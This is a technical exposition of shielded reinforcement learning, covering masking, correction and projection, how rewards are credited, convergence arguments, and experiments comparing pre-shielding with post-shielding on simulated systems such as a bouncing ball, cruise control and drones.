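How well an agent learns behind a shield depends on details of the learning update. With masking, the update must ignore the actions that the shield forbids. With correction, the environment responds to the shield's replacement action instead of the one the agent proposed, so the designer must decide which action to credit for the result.

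### One training step with masking

In Q-learning, a step with masking goes as follows:

1. The shield looks up the set $\nu(s)$ of permitted actions for the current state.
2. The agent takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value or, when exploring, a random permitted action.
3. The environment carries out this action $a$ and returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$.
4. The agent updates its estimate for the action it took:

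$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \nu(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The update differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the maximum, which covers only the actions the shield permits in the next state. The restriction matters because the agent never tries a forbidden action, so that action's estimate stays at its starting value.

In the bouncing-ball game, for example, every hit gives a reward of −1, so all true values are zero or negative. Suppose the estimates start at 0, and the agent reaches a state where the shield permits only a hit, with a true value of −30. The estimate for leaving the ball alone is still 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum over all actions would make the future value 0 instead of −29.7 in the update for the previous step, so the estimates would give the agent no reason to avoid that state. Krasowski and colleagues give the same restricted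 maximum for deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

Policy-gradient methods work differently. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising the probability of those that turn out better than average. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the most common example. Its network gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the masked version sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest:

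$$\pi_\nu(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in \nu(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \nu(s)$$

If a car's policy is to brake with probability 20%, coast with 30% and accelerate with 50%, and the shield forbids accelerating, the car brakes with probability 40% and coasts with 60%.

The update has to use these masked probabilities too. PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one and limits how far their ratio can move. If the old probability of coasting were masked and the new one were not, coasting would seem to have dropped from 60% to 30% before the agent had learned anything.

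Masking also determines what the gradient can teach. The network normally computes a score $z_a$ for every action and makes the probability proportional to $e^{z_a}$, so

$$\log \pi_\nu(a \mid s) = z_a - \log \sum_{b \in \nu(s)} e^{z_b}.$$

The scores of forbidden actions don't appear in this formula, so the update in state $s$ doesn't directly raise or lower them, though they may still change because the same network weights produce all the scores. The agent therefore learns to choose well among permitted actions but not how bad the forbidden ones are.

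### Which action gets the credit under correction

Suppose the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues contains 96 litres, and its valve is closed but free to open. The agent proposes to open the valve, but the shield keeps it closed. Suppose also that the reward is minus the heater's energy use, keeping the valve closed has a true value of −12, and all value estimates start at 0.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the executed action. The estimate for keeping the valve closed then correctly approaches −12, but the estimate for opening it stays at 0, so the agent will propose opening the valve every time it returns to this state. The behavior is still safe, but in a state with several permitted actions, the shield's replacement rule would keep making the choice that the agent should be learning to make. The 0 also inflates the estimates of earlier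 states unless the agent restricts the maximum in its update to permitted actions.

When the shield replaces an action, Alshiekh and colleagues update the policy for both the proposed action and the executed one. They consider giving the proposed action either the reward that the replacement earned or a penalty.

| What the agent updates | Estimate for the forbidden action | What the agent learns to propose |
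|---|---|---|
| Executed action only, with the reward | Stays at its starting value | Possibly the forbidden action, again and again |
| Proposed action, with the reward | Approaches the value of the replacement | Either action, since both have the same effect |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | Falls below the value of the replacement | A permitted action |

When the shield replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, the training algorithm may assign the safe action's reward to the forbidden action. The agent then has no reason to avoid choosing the forbidden action and may rely on the shield indefinitely. If the agent receives a penalty for that choice instead, it learns to follow the rule without ever breaking it, because the shield blocks the forbidden action each time.

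In principle, the penalty doesn't change which behavior is best, because the agent can get the same result without the penalty by proposing the replacement action. But the size of the penalty matters if it replaces the reward, as it does in Alshiekh and colleagues' scheme. If running the heater normally gives a reward of −3 per second and a forbidden proposal scores −1, the agent scores higher when it is penalized. Krasowski and colleagues instead add the penalty to the reward, which avoids this problem.

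Many policy-gradient methods assume that the actions they learn from came from the current policy, which complicates the choice between crediting the proposed action and the executed one. Suppose the car from the earlier example uses correction, and the shield replaces accelerating with braking. The policy chooses to brake 20% of the time, but the car brakes 70% of the time. If the agent credits every executed action as though the policy had chosen it, it updates braking 3.5 times as often as the method assumes. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect crediting the proposed action to suit such "on-policy" methods. They expect crediting the executed action to suit "off-policy" methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

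### Letting the agent rank its actions

A shield that receives only one proposed action has no information about the agent's second choice. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list instead. The shield executes the highest-ranked permitted action and chooses one itself only if every action on the list is forbidden. The agent can also update several estimates in one step. If it submits three actions and all are forbidden, it makes four updates, one for each proposal and one for the shield's choice.

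Ranking all actions by Q-value has the same effect on behavior as masking, as does choosing replacements by Q-value. The ranking can leave out one action without changing this. With four possible moves and three of them ranked, the shield picks an unranked move only when all three ranked moves are forbidden, and then only one move is left.

### Why learning can still converge

Some algorithms provably find the best policy in any finite MDP, given enough time. Table-based Q-learning does so if the agent keeps trying every available action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such proofs also apply to shielded learning.

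Their argument treats the environment and the shield as a single new environment. Its state is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the state of the original environment and $q$ is the state of the shield, such as the time for which a valve must stay open. With masking, the new environment simply offers fewer actions. With correction, it accepts every proposal $a$ but responds as the old environment would to the shield's output $\sigma(s,q,a)$:

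$$P'(s' \mid s,q,a) = P(s' \mid s,\, \sigma(s,q,a))$$

The shield's current state and what it observes determine its next state. The probabilities of what happens next therefore depend only on the current environment state, the current shield state and the agent's choice, so the environment and shield together form an MDP. An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on every MDP will find the best policy that the shield allows.

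In the new environment, the agent's action is the one it proposes, so the proof requires crediting the reward to the proposed action, even when the shield replaces it. An extra update for the executed action is harmless, because proposing that action would have led to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

One of the argument's three conditions is that the agent must see the shield's state wherever it makes a difference. An agent that sees only a water level of 50 litres can't predict what will happen if it proposes closing the valve, since that depends on how long the valve has been open. The agent doesn't need to see the shield's state if the rule concerns only the current state and the agent's observation already determines the state of the abstraction. "Never hit a wall" is usually a rule of this kind.

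The replacement rule may be random, but its probabilities for each state and proposal must also stay fixed over time. This seems to rule out the popular choice of substituting the permitted action with the highest Q-value, because Q-values change during learning. To avoid this problem, the agent can submit its Q-values as a ranking. The changing values are then part of its action, and the shield's rule stays fixed. Alternatively, the agent can treat the step as masking, crediting the executed action and taking the maximum Q-value over permitted actions.

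Finally, the shield must not change. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) deliberately breaks this condition. Its method starts without a model and builds one from the agent's experience during training. The algorithm merges situations that look similar, which lets the shield block some dangerous actions before the agent has tried them. The shield permits actions it has no information about, since the agent could otherwise hardly explore. Waga and colleagues report significantly fewer undesired events in training and often better controllers, but the method can't rule out accidents. The convergence argument doesn't apply while the shield is changing. If the shield stops changing, the argument applies from then on, as long as the agent continues to explore and its learning rate is still high enough.

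The convergence argument doesn't apply to most modern agents, because deep Q-learning and PPO with neural networks have no general proof of convergence to the best policy even without a shield. Even for table-based methods, the proof doesn't establish how long learning takes.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields during training in four settings. The types of shield differed most clearly in the grid worlds, where a robot learned by table-based Q-learning to visit coloured regions in a given order. The robot had to avoid walls in both grids. In the 9×9 grid, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and in the 15×9 grid, it also had to avoid another agent circling the centre.

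In the 15×9 grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected proposals found the best path. The robots that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths.

The advantage of ranking makes sense because the robot has only four moves, so a list of three makes the shield execute the same action that masking would. When the shield blocks a single proposal, it substitutes a fixed permitted move that may have nothing to do with the robot's goal. The penalty's effect is harder to explain, since the penalty shouldn't change which path is best. It may have slowed learning so much that training ended too early. In the 9×9 grid, however, a robot with three ranked actions and a penalty did reach the maximum reward.

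The simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block. It used deep Q-learning to choose among eight headings, and its shield needed only one input, which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car, trained without penalties for the shield's corrections, learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed.

In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers from the simulator. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. It prevented all violations of these two rules but didn't change the score.

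In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took significantly less time. This held for Q-learning and SARSA, a variant that updates with the value of the next action taken instead of the highest value among the possible next actions.

These experiments show that a shield can make training safe without making the result worse, and that it often speeds up learning. The speedup is harder to judge from the reward curves alone. In the grids and the car simulation, a violation lowers the reward, so an agent that can't violate the rule scores higher even if it has learned nothing more about the task. Agents with a correcting shield also made extra updates whenever the shield intervened. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs per curve, so small differences are unreliable.

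### Shielded training with standard software

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to learning software. For years before that, anyone training a shielded agent had to write this connection themselves. TempestPy works with Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. It computes a threshold shield once, before training starts, from a model, a safety rule and a risk limit.

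The library then places one of two wrappers around the environment. A wrapper is code that passes messages between the agent and the environment and can change them. PreShieldWrapper applies the shield by masking, and PostShieldWrapper by correction. PostShieldWrapper works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections may bias the learning signal.

An ordinary algorithm inside PostShieldWrapper records the action it sent, so it credits the reward to its own proposal. By the convergence argument, this is correct if the agent will always have the same shield with a fixed replacement rule. But the resulting estimate describes the proposal and the shield together, so it would be misleading if an engineer later removed the shield or changed its replacement rule.

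Pranger and Könighofer tested masked PPO against ordinary PPO in two grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In one, the agent has to cross slippery tiles without sliding into lava. Shielded agents with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% reached high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other grid, which had an opponent and a zero-risk shield, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

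The reported training runs use only the masking wrapper, so they don't measure how serious the bias from correction is. They also use small grids, for which the library generates the model automatically, so the model matches the environment. For other environments, users have to build the model themselves.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports similar tests with masked PPO and a delivery drone, also averaged over five runs. In one test, a second drone tried to collide with the delivery drone. The shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, and both ended with similar rewards. In another test, wind could blow the drone into buildings. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or a zero-risk shield, which forced the drone to fly around a building instead of between two buildings. In these examples,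 a shield helped most when it handled a difficult part of the task without blocking good routes.

### When the shield moves an action to the nearest safe one

Many controllers choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any steering angle between two limits. A shield can then use projection, a form of correction that replaces a forbidden action $a$ with the closest permitted one:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{b \in \nu(s)} \lVert b - a \rVert^2$$

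Projection replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one, which isn't always the best. Suppose the permitted steering angles run from 0 to 4 degrees, and an agent proposes 6. Projection gives 4 degrees, even if the Q-value is 2 for 4 degrees and 7 for 1 degree. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, therefore recommend that Q-learning agents choose the permitted action with the highest estimated Q-value, which amounts to masking.

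Krasowski and colleagues summarise that paper differently, as finding that Q-learning needs no change if the agent credits each outcome to the action it proposed. The two statements concern different value estimates. Gros and colleagues assume Q-values that are accurate only for permitted actions, so the value at 6 degrees may be meaningless. If the agent instead learns the value of proposing 6 degrees and having the shield change it to 4, the convergence argument applies in principle, and the agent can learn that proposing 1 is better.

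A subtler problem with policy-gradient methods is that limiting one part of an action can make the policy worse at choosing another. Suppose a car's policy outputs an acceleration and a steering angle, and the shield limits the acceleration to 1. The policy proposes $(1.5,\ 0.3)$ and the car carries out $(1,\ 0.3)$. Proposing a slightly higher acceleration would not change what the car does, but if faster driving appears to increase the reward, the ordinary gradient keeps raising the proposed acceleration. Because the same parameters also determine the steering, these useless updates can make the steering worse.

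Gros and colleagues remove the bias by inserting a matrix $M$ into the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected performance, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $A(s,a)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behavior. The matrix deletes the directions in which the shield blocks movement. For the car it is

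$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the agent learns only about steering in that state.

If the policy chooses its actions at random, the correction is simpler. The agent uses the probability of its original proposal together with the outcome of the executed action. The executed action has no ordinary probability density, because projection moves many proposals to the same point on the boundary. Gros and colleagues trained a controller this way in a small simulated system, but they didn't train one with the uncorrected gradient for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the bias does.

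An unbiased gradient can still leave the agent stuck. Suppose the best acceleration is 0.8 and the policy proposes 1.5. If the policy lowers its proposal to 1.4, the shield still reduces it to 1, so the gradient shows no improvement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect "action aliasing", because the agent can't distinguish between proposals that the shield maps to the same action. It occurs whether the designer treats the shield as part of the environment or builds it into the policy as a final differentiable layer. In the latter case, the gradient loses its component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

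Krasowski and colleagues describe a penalty that can break the tie. It grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. A proposal of 1.4 then scores better than one of 1.5, so the agent gradually moves back towards the permitted range, where it can find 0.8.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches during training on two tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All shielded agents stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still violated the rules after learning converged.

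On the drone task, which showed the differences more clearly, replacing a forbidden action with a random permitted one gave the highest average reward. Replacement helps the agent explore because the substitute can come from anywhere in the permitted range, whereas projection concentrates the agent's experience on the boundary of that range.

The comparison may understate how well masking can work. No method existed for masking continuous actions, so the researchers introduced a simple one that shrinks the agent's range of actions to fit inside the permitted set. The shrunken range has to be a box with the same centre as the full range, which can exclude many safe actions. Masking a short list of actions doesn't exclude safe actions in this way, so the result provides little evidence about it. Brosowsky and colleagues, whose study Krasowski and colleagues review, found that agents learned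 a driving task slightly faster with masking than with projection.

How credit was assigned also made a large difference. For both replacement and projection, adding a penalty for forbidden proposals gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and these agents outperformed the average of the unshielded agents. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, so the review's advice to do so doesn't always hold. These results average over on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which may need different treatment.

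The success of penalties contrasts with the 15×9 grid, where penalised robots missed the best path. The difference may depend on how close a task's best behavior is to the edge of the safe set. For a balanced pendulum or a hovering drone, the best behavior is well inside the set, so an agent loses little by keeping away from the edge. In other tasks, such as following another car as closely as possible, the best behavior is close to the edge. An agent that explores at random will often propose forbidden actions there, and a penalty may teach it to keep a larger distance than safety requires.

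## Why adding the shield after learning changes the result

A post-shielded agent learns without the shield, so its plan may rely on actions that the shield will later block. The plan as a whole can then be poor even if each correction is sensible. How much this reduces performance depends on the task, and in some tasks it has no effect.

### The corrected controller is itself a permitted policy

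Write $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over a run, leaving out any penalty that applies only in training. Let $\Pi_\nu$ be the set of all policies that choose only actions the shield permits. Pre-shielding searches this set for the lowest cost,

$$C^*_\nu = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\nu} C(\pi).$$

Post-shielding starts from a finished controller $\pi_0$ and corrects its actions with a shield $\sigma$. Together, the controller and the shield assign a permitted action to every state, so the combination $\sigma \circ \pi_0$ is also a policy in $\Pi_\nu$. Therefore

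$$C(\sigma \circ \pi_0) \ge C^*_\nu.$$

This holds for any controller and any replacement rule, including a random one, because $\Pi_\nu$ includes random policies. As in the convergence argument, the state has to include any memory the shield has.

Post-shielding loses nothing if the best unshielded policy never needs correction. Without a shield, the agent minimises $C(\pi) + d\,P(\pi)$, where $P(\pi)$ is the probability of a crash and $d$ is the penalty for one. Permitted policies never crash, so the penalty adds nothing to their cost. If the policy that minimises the penalised cost uses only permitted actions, it therefore has the lowest cost $C$ of any policy in $\Pi_\nu$. The shield leaves it unchanged, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

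### A shortcut that the shield blocks

Suppose an agent has to travel from A to a goal. The long road leads straight to the goal at a cost of 6, and the short road leads to B at a cost of 1. From B, the agent can reach the goal by a dash that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of a crash, or by a safe detour that costs 10.

Without a shield, the short road followed by the dash has an expected cost of $2 + 0.1d$, and the long road has a cost of 6, so the agent learns to take the short road whenever $d$ is below 40. If an engineer then adds a shield, the agent still drives to B, where the shield blocks the dash and leaves only the detour, bringing the total cost to 11. An agent trained with the shield takes the long road instead, at a cost of 6.

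The difference comes from a single estimate. These are the expected costs that each agent learns if $d = 10$:

| Choice | Learned without the shield | Learned with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| A: long road | 6 | 6 |
| A: short road | 3 | 11 |
| B: dash | 2 | Blocked |
| B: detour | 10 | 10 |

The post-shielded agent's estimates for the detour and the long road are correct, but its estimate of 3 for the short road is wrong because it is based on the dash being available.

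When $d$ is above 40, the unshielded agent also takes the long road, so the two arrangements give the same result. The threshold is the saving from the risky route divided by the chance of a crash, here $(6-2)/0.1$. If the crash probability were 0.1% instead of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000. And if the shield blocks the dash only because its abstraction is too cautious, the dash never actually causes a crash, so no penalty would make the agent avoid it.

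Corrections don't always make performance worse. If the long road cost 12, the short road with the detour would be the best safe route, at 11. The post-shielded agent would need a correction on every trip but would still do as well as the pre-shielded one.

The loss can also be unlimited. Suppose the only safe action at B is to drive back to A, with a penalty of 1. A post-shielded agent that always prefers the short road drives to B, returns to A and repeats this forever. It never breaks the safety rule, which doesn't require it to arrive. If it randomly chose the long road 1% of the time, it would eventually arrive, but after an average of 99 round trips and with an average total penalty of 204.

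Engineers see a milder form of this loop in practice. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes "chattering", in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and a safety filter keeps stopping it, so the machine moves jerkily and inefficiently. (A safety filter does the same job as a shield, but usually works directly on a continuous system instead of a finite abstraction.) The paper attributes chattering to controllers designed without regard for the filter, and gives the example of a small drone that tracked its path poorly for this reason.

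### Why a better replacement action does not repair the plan

A good replacement rule helps when the shield permits several actions. If B also had a second safe detour with a cost of 14, choosing between the two at random would give an average trip cost of 13, and always choosing the lower-cost one would give 11. No replacement rule can reduce the cost to 6, because the agent is already at B when the shield first intervenes.

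The loss can be split up by decision. Let $Q^*_\nu(s,a)$ be the lowest expected cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent uses only permitted actions from then on, and let $V^*_\nu(s)$ be the lowest such cost over all permitted actions in $s$. For runs that end at the goal,

$$C(\sigma\circ\pi_0) - C^*_\nu = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(Q^*_\nu(s_t,a_t) - V^*_\nu(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the action actually executed at step $t$. Each term is the extra cost of one decision compared with the best permitted one. In the route example, the term is $11 - 6 = 5$ at A and $10 - 10 = 0$ at B. The entire loss arises at A, where the shield does not intervene, and the correction at B is the best one possible.

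A replacement rule can change only the decisions that the shield overrules. At A, the short road leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe, so a minimally interfering shield must permit it. This fits a result from Brorholt and colleagues. Their best replacement rule for the cruise control cut the cost by only 5% compared with random replacement, while pre-shielding cut it by 39%.

For the same reason, it isn't enough to let the finished agent pick its highest-valued permitted action. Gros and colleagues prove that this rule gives the optimal safe policy if the Q-values are correct for the restricted problem, but an agent trained without the shield has learned Q-values for the unrestricted problem. At A, it picks the short road with or without a mask, since the shield permits both roads.

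Some filters intervene earlier. The model predictive filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues simulates the controller's likely proposals over the next few steps and looks for the safe plan that needs the smallest total correction, weighted by step. Such a filter might turn the agent away from the short road at A if that took less correction than stopping it at B. However, it minimises corrections, not the cost of the trip, so it finds the lower-cost route only when that route also needs the least correction. A shield that minimised the trip's cost would have to solve the agent's learning problem itself.

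### Unfamiliar states and wasted practice

So far we have assumed that the finished agent has the true costs of its own problem. Real agents have estimates, which tend to be most accurate in the states the agent visited most during learning. The shield's corrections can take the agent away from those states.

Suppose the detour leads to a junction C, from which one road to the goal costs 9 and another 20. An unshielded agent that prefers the dash and explores at random in 10% of its steps takes the detour on about 5% of its visits to B, so in 1,000 visits it reaches C about 50 times. If its early estimates favour the worse road at C, it will try the better one only two or three times, which may be too few to correct the estimates if the costs vary a lot from trip to trip. Once the shield blocks the dash, every trip goes through C, and a wrong choice there raises the total cost from 11 to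 22.

A pre-shielded agent that has settled on the long road may have learned just as little about C, but it has no reason to go there. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe training with the filter as training on the system that will later be evaluated.

Unshielded training also spends effort on behavior that the shield will rule out, because the agent has to learn how bad the forbidden actions are and what to do in the states they lead to. A neural network uses the same parameters for these estimates and for the ones the agent will need later. If a crash ends the run, the agent also gets less practice at later stages of the task. With a 2% chance of a crash per step, only about 13% of runs reach step 100.

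In the bouncing-ball game, Brorholt and colleagues found that the pre-shielded strategy was much simpler than the post-shielded one and that learning converged faster. They attribute both results to the pre-shielded agent not exploring unsafe regions. The post-shielded strategy is the original unshielded strategy with hits forced in some states, so it keeps whatever the agent learned for the other states, whether or not that still makes sense.

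### When training behind a shield still ignores it

Training with the shield active does not by itself correct the estimate for the short road. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) introduces a general model for agents whose executed action may differ from the one their policy selects, with restrictions on the permitted actions as a simple example. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Q-learning and one version of SARSA do not account for such modifications, because their updates are calculated as if the agent's next choice will be executed unchanged.

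In the route example, suppose the shield corrects the agent during training and the agent credits each cost to the executed action. The estimate for the dash then stays at its starting value, say 0. If the update takes the minimum over all actions at B, the estimated cost of the short road is only $1 + 0 = 1$. The agent therefore keeps choosing that road, at an actual cost of 11, just as a post-shielded agent does.

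The usual remedies work here too. The agent can take the minimum over permitted actions only, or assign the cost to the proposed action. It can also use the version of SARSA that updates with the action executed in the next step, which the survey describes as taking later modifications into account. With any of these, the estimate for the short road approaches 11, and the agent learns to take the long road.

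### What is proven about learning under a filter

The inequality assumes that pre-shielding can find the best permitted policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can under ideal conditions, and that this policy is also the best of all safe policies.

The analysis starts from a task in which the agent must maximise its expected discounted reward while keeping the probability of ever reaching a failure state at exactly zero. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the safe set. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

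The agent trains in a "filtered MDP", where proposing action $a$ has the effect and earns the reward of $\phi(s,a)$. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The safe set is not empty, and the states, actions and probabilities satisfy some technical conditions.
2. Every training episode starts in the safe set.
3. The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
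4. A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

Under these assumptions, every training run stays safe and learning algorithms keep their usual convergence guarantees, much as Alshiekh and colleagues argued. The new result is that if a policy's expected return in the filtered MDP is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible there, the same policy, run through the same filter, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original task.

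The core of the proof is one equation. For any estimate $V$ of the value of future states,

$$\max_{a}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big],$$

where the next state $s'$ on the left follows from the filtered action. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, so the left side can't be larger. It also leaves safe proposals alone, so every safe action remains available and the left side can't be smaller. (The paper uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.) The optimal values of the two problems satisfy the same equation, which has only one bounded solution, so they are equal.

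Both properties of the filter matter. If a filter let some unsafe action through, the left side could be too large. If it blocked a safe action, the agent might lose the best safe policy, and the theorem would no longer apply. In the route example, a shield that also blocked the long road would leave both agents with a penalty of 11. The inequality between pre-shielding and post-shielding would still hold, but pre-shielding would have no advantage.

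*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves a related result: for shields that move an action to the nearest safe one, the best achievable value is the same whether the designer treats the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. This result compares only policies under a given shield. Oh and colleagues add that, if the shield is perfect, no safe policy outside that comparison can do better.

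Oh and colleagues describe their result as a "complete separation" between safety and performance, in which the agent can learn without being aware of the filter. But the filter has to be in place during training, because the training data must show what happens after each correction. The theorem therefore does not support adding a filter after training. In the route example, an agent trained with the filter but unaware of it would still learn that proposing a dash costs 10.

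### When neither agent is optimal

These arguments apply to policies at or near the optimum. Real agents train for a limited time, and a pre-shielded agent that trains badly can do worse than a post-shielded one. The inequality guarantees only that some permitted policy is at least as good as the corrected controller, and a particular training run may not find that policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* illustrates this with a simulated quadrotor. The researchers held the state fixed, trained a network to estimate the value of each action, and then improved a proposed action in 50 small steps. Without a shield, the proposals reached the best safe action, which in this state was also the best action overall. With the shield treated as part of the environment, the proposals never entered the safe set, and projecting them onto it would not have given the best safe action.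 Because of action aliasing, the estimated value was flat in the direction that led back into the set. Since the best action overall was already safe, adding the shield after learning would not have reduced performance in this state, and including it during learning only made learning harder. According to the paper, errors in the value estimates can lessen the problem because they keep the estimated value from being perfectly flat.

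With post-shielding, learning more about the unshielded task can make the corrected controller worse. Take the route example with $d = 10$, and suppose the agent crashes in one of its first two dashes. It estimates the penalty at $1 + 5 = 6$ for the dash and 7 for the short road, so it prefers the long road. If the engineer stopped training and added the shield now, the agent's total penalty would be 6. With more practice, it would learn that the dash's average penalty is only 2 and switch to the short road, where its total penalty under the shield would be 11.

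A penalty above the threshold also may not teach the agent to avoid the short road. With a crash probability of 0.1% and a penalty of 10,000, the best unshielded policy takes the long road. But an agent that has dashed 500 times has a 61% chance of never having crashed, and without a crash it has no evidence against the short road.

The filter may be imperfect too. Oh and colleagues report that exact methods for computing the safe set do not scale beyond six continuous state variables, so they approximated it with neural networks in their experiments. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside walls in the other, with five random seeds per method. One filter simulated whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action, and no violations occurred in training. A simpler filter, which relied directly on the learned safety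 estimates, allowed some violations, but fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Agents trained with a filter ended with rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents.

On the circle task, the agent with the stopping check did better than the same algorithm without a filter. The theorem doesn't explain this, because every safe policy was also available to the unfiltered agent. Most likely the unfiltered agent had not found its own best policy, and the filter helped by keeping exploration away from the walls, as Oh and colleagues suggest. They did not add a filter to the unfiltered agents after training, so their results don't measure how much performance post-shielding would have lost.

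## Experiments comparing pre-shielding and post-shielding

Theory shows that adding the shield after training can reduce performance, but not by how much. Brorholt and colleagues compared pre-shielding and post-shielding on five simulated systems and found that pre-shielding did better. Other groups mostly found the same. However, the advantage is much smaller when the unshielded agent trains with a well-chosen penalty, and it may disappear when the task gives the agent little reason to break the rule.

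### Five systems and three kinds of agent

The researchers trained unshielded agents, each with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for safety violations. They tested each trained agent alone and with post-shielding, and compared it with a pre-shielded agent.

All the agents learned in Uppaal Stratego, the Aalborg group's learning tool, for 1,500 to 12,000 episodes. The researchers repeated the training and evaluation ten times for each setting, with 1,000 evaluation runs each time, and averaged the results. They left the violation penalty out of the evaluation, so the cost measures only how well the agent did its task.

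| System | Actions | What the cost measures | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Move fast or slowly | Total price of the moves | Time runs out before the finish |
| Bouncing ball | Hit the ball or leave it alone | Hits in 120 seconds | The ball lies almost still |
| Cruise control | Accelerate, keep speed or slow down | Distance to the car in front | The cars crash |
| Voltage converter | Store or release energy | Accumulated error plus number of switches in 120 microseconds | Output more than half a volt off target |
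| Oil pump | Pump on or off | Oil volume, added up over 120 seconds | Volume outside its limits |

In the random walk, the agent has to cover a fixed distance before time runs out. Fast moves cover more ground in less time but carry a higher penalty, and the distance and duration of each move vary at random.

For each system, Brorholt and colleagues plotted the average cost, the safety violations of the unshielded agents and the shield interventions for the post-shielded agents. The trends were similar across systems. When the penalty was low, unshielded agents had the lowest costs but also the most safety violations. Pre-shielding gave lower costs than post-shielding.

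An unshielded agent's low cost means little by itself. A player that never hits the ball has a cost of zero, because the evaluation adds no cost for losing the ball. Comparing pre-shielding with post-shielding is more informative, since both enforce the rule.

Four of the five systems offer only two actions. When the shield forbids one, it can only substitute the other, so no replacement rule could do better. Post-shielding in these systems therefore produces the same behavior as masking a finished agent's actions, and its higher cost must come from what the agent learned before it had a shield.

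### The bouncing ball in numbers

Brorholt's master's thesis contains an earlier version of the experiment with exact figures for the ball. These are the results after 12,000 training runs, each covering 120 seconds:

| Penalty for losing the ball | Hits without a shield | Balls lost per run without a shield | Hits with post-shielding | Hits forced by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.06 | 69 | 69 |
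| 100 | 40.5 | 0.054 | 67 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 39.5 | 0.006 | 64 | 41 |

The pre-shielded agent needed 37 hits and lost no balls. That is 42% fewer hits than the best post-shielded agent in the table.

With a penalty of 10 per loss, the agent learned never to hit the ball and to accept about five losses per run, for a total penalty of about 50. The strategy that the agent in the next row found would have had a lower total under the same penalties, about 41. After the researchers added the shield, the agent hit the ball only when the shield forced it to.

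The agent with a penalty of 1,000 lost a ball only about once in 170 runs, yet the shield forced it to hit 41 times per run. Most of the choices the shield overruled would therefore probably have been harmless, so the penalty gave the agent little reason to avoid them. The forced hits hurt performance because they can come at a poor moment in the ball's arc.

More training didn't help either. Between 1,500 and 12,000 training runs, the number of hits for this agent fell from 41.1 to 39.5 without the shield but rose from 61.5 to 63.7 with it. This fits the earlier argument that an agent can get better at the unshielded task while getting worse at the shielded one. But the change is small, and the thesis gives conflicting figures for the number of repetitions.

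The thesis also isolates the effect of timing better than the 2023 paper does. In the thesis, the shield corrected actions during training instead of masking them, so both shielded agents used correction and differed only in when they received the shield. The large gap therefore doesn't depend on masking, at least for the ball.

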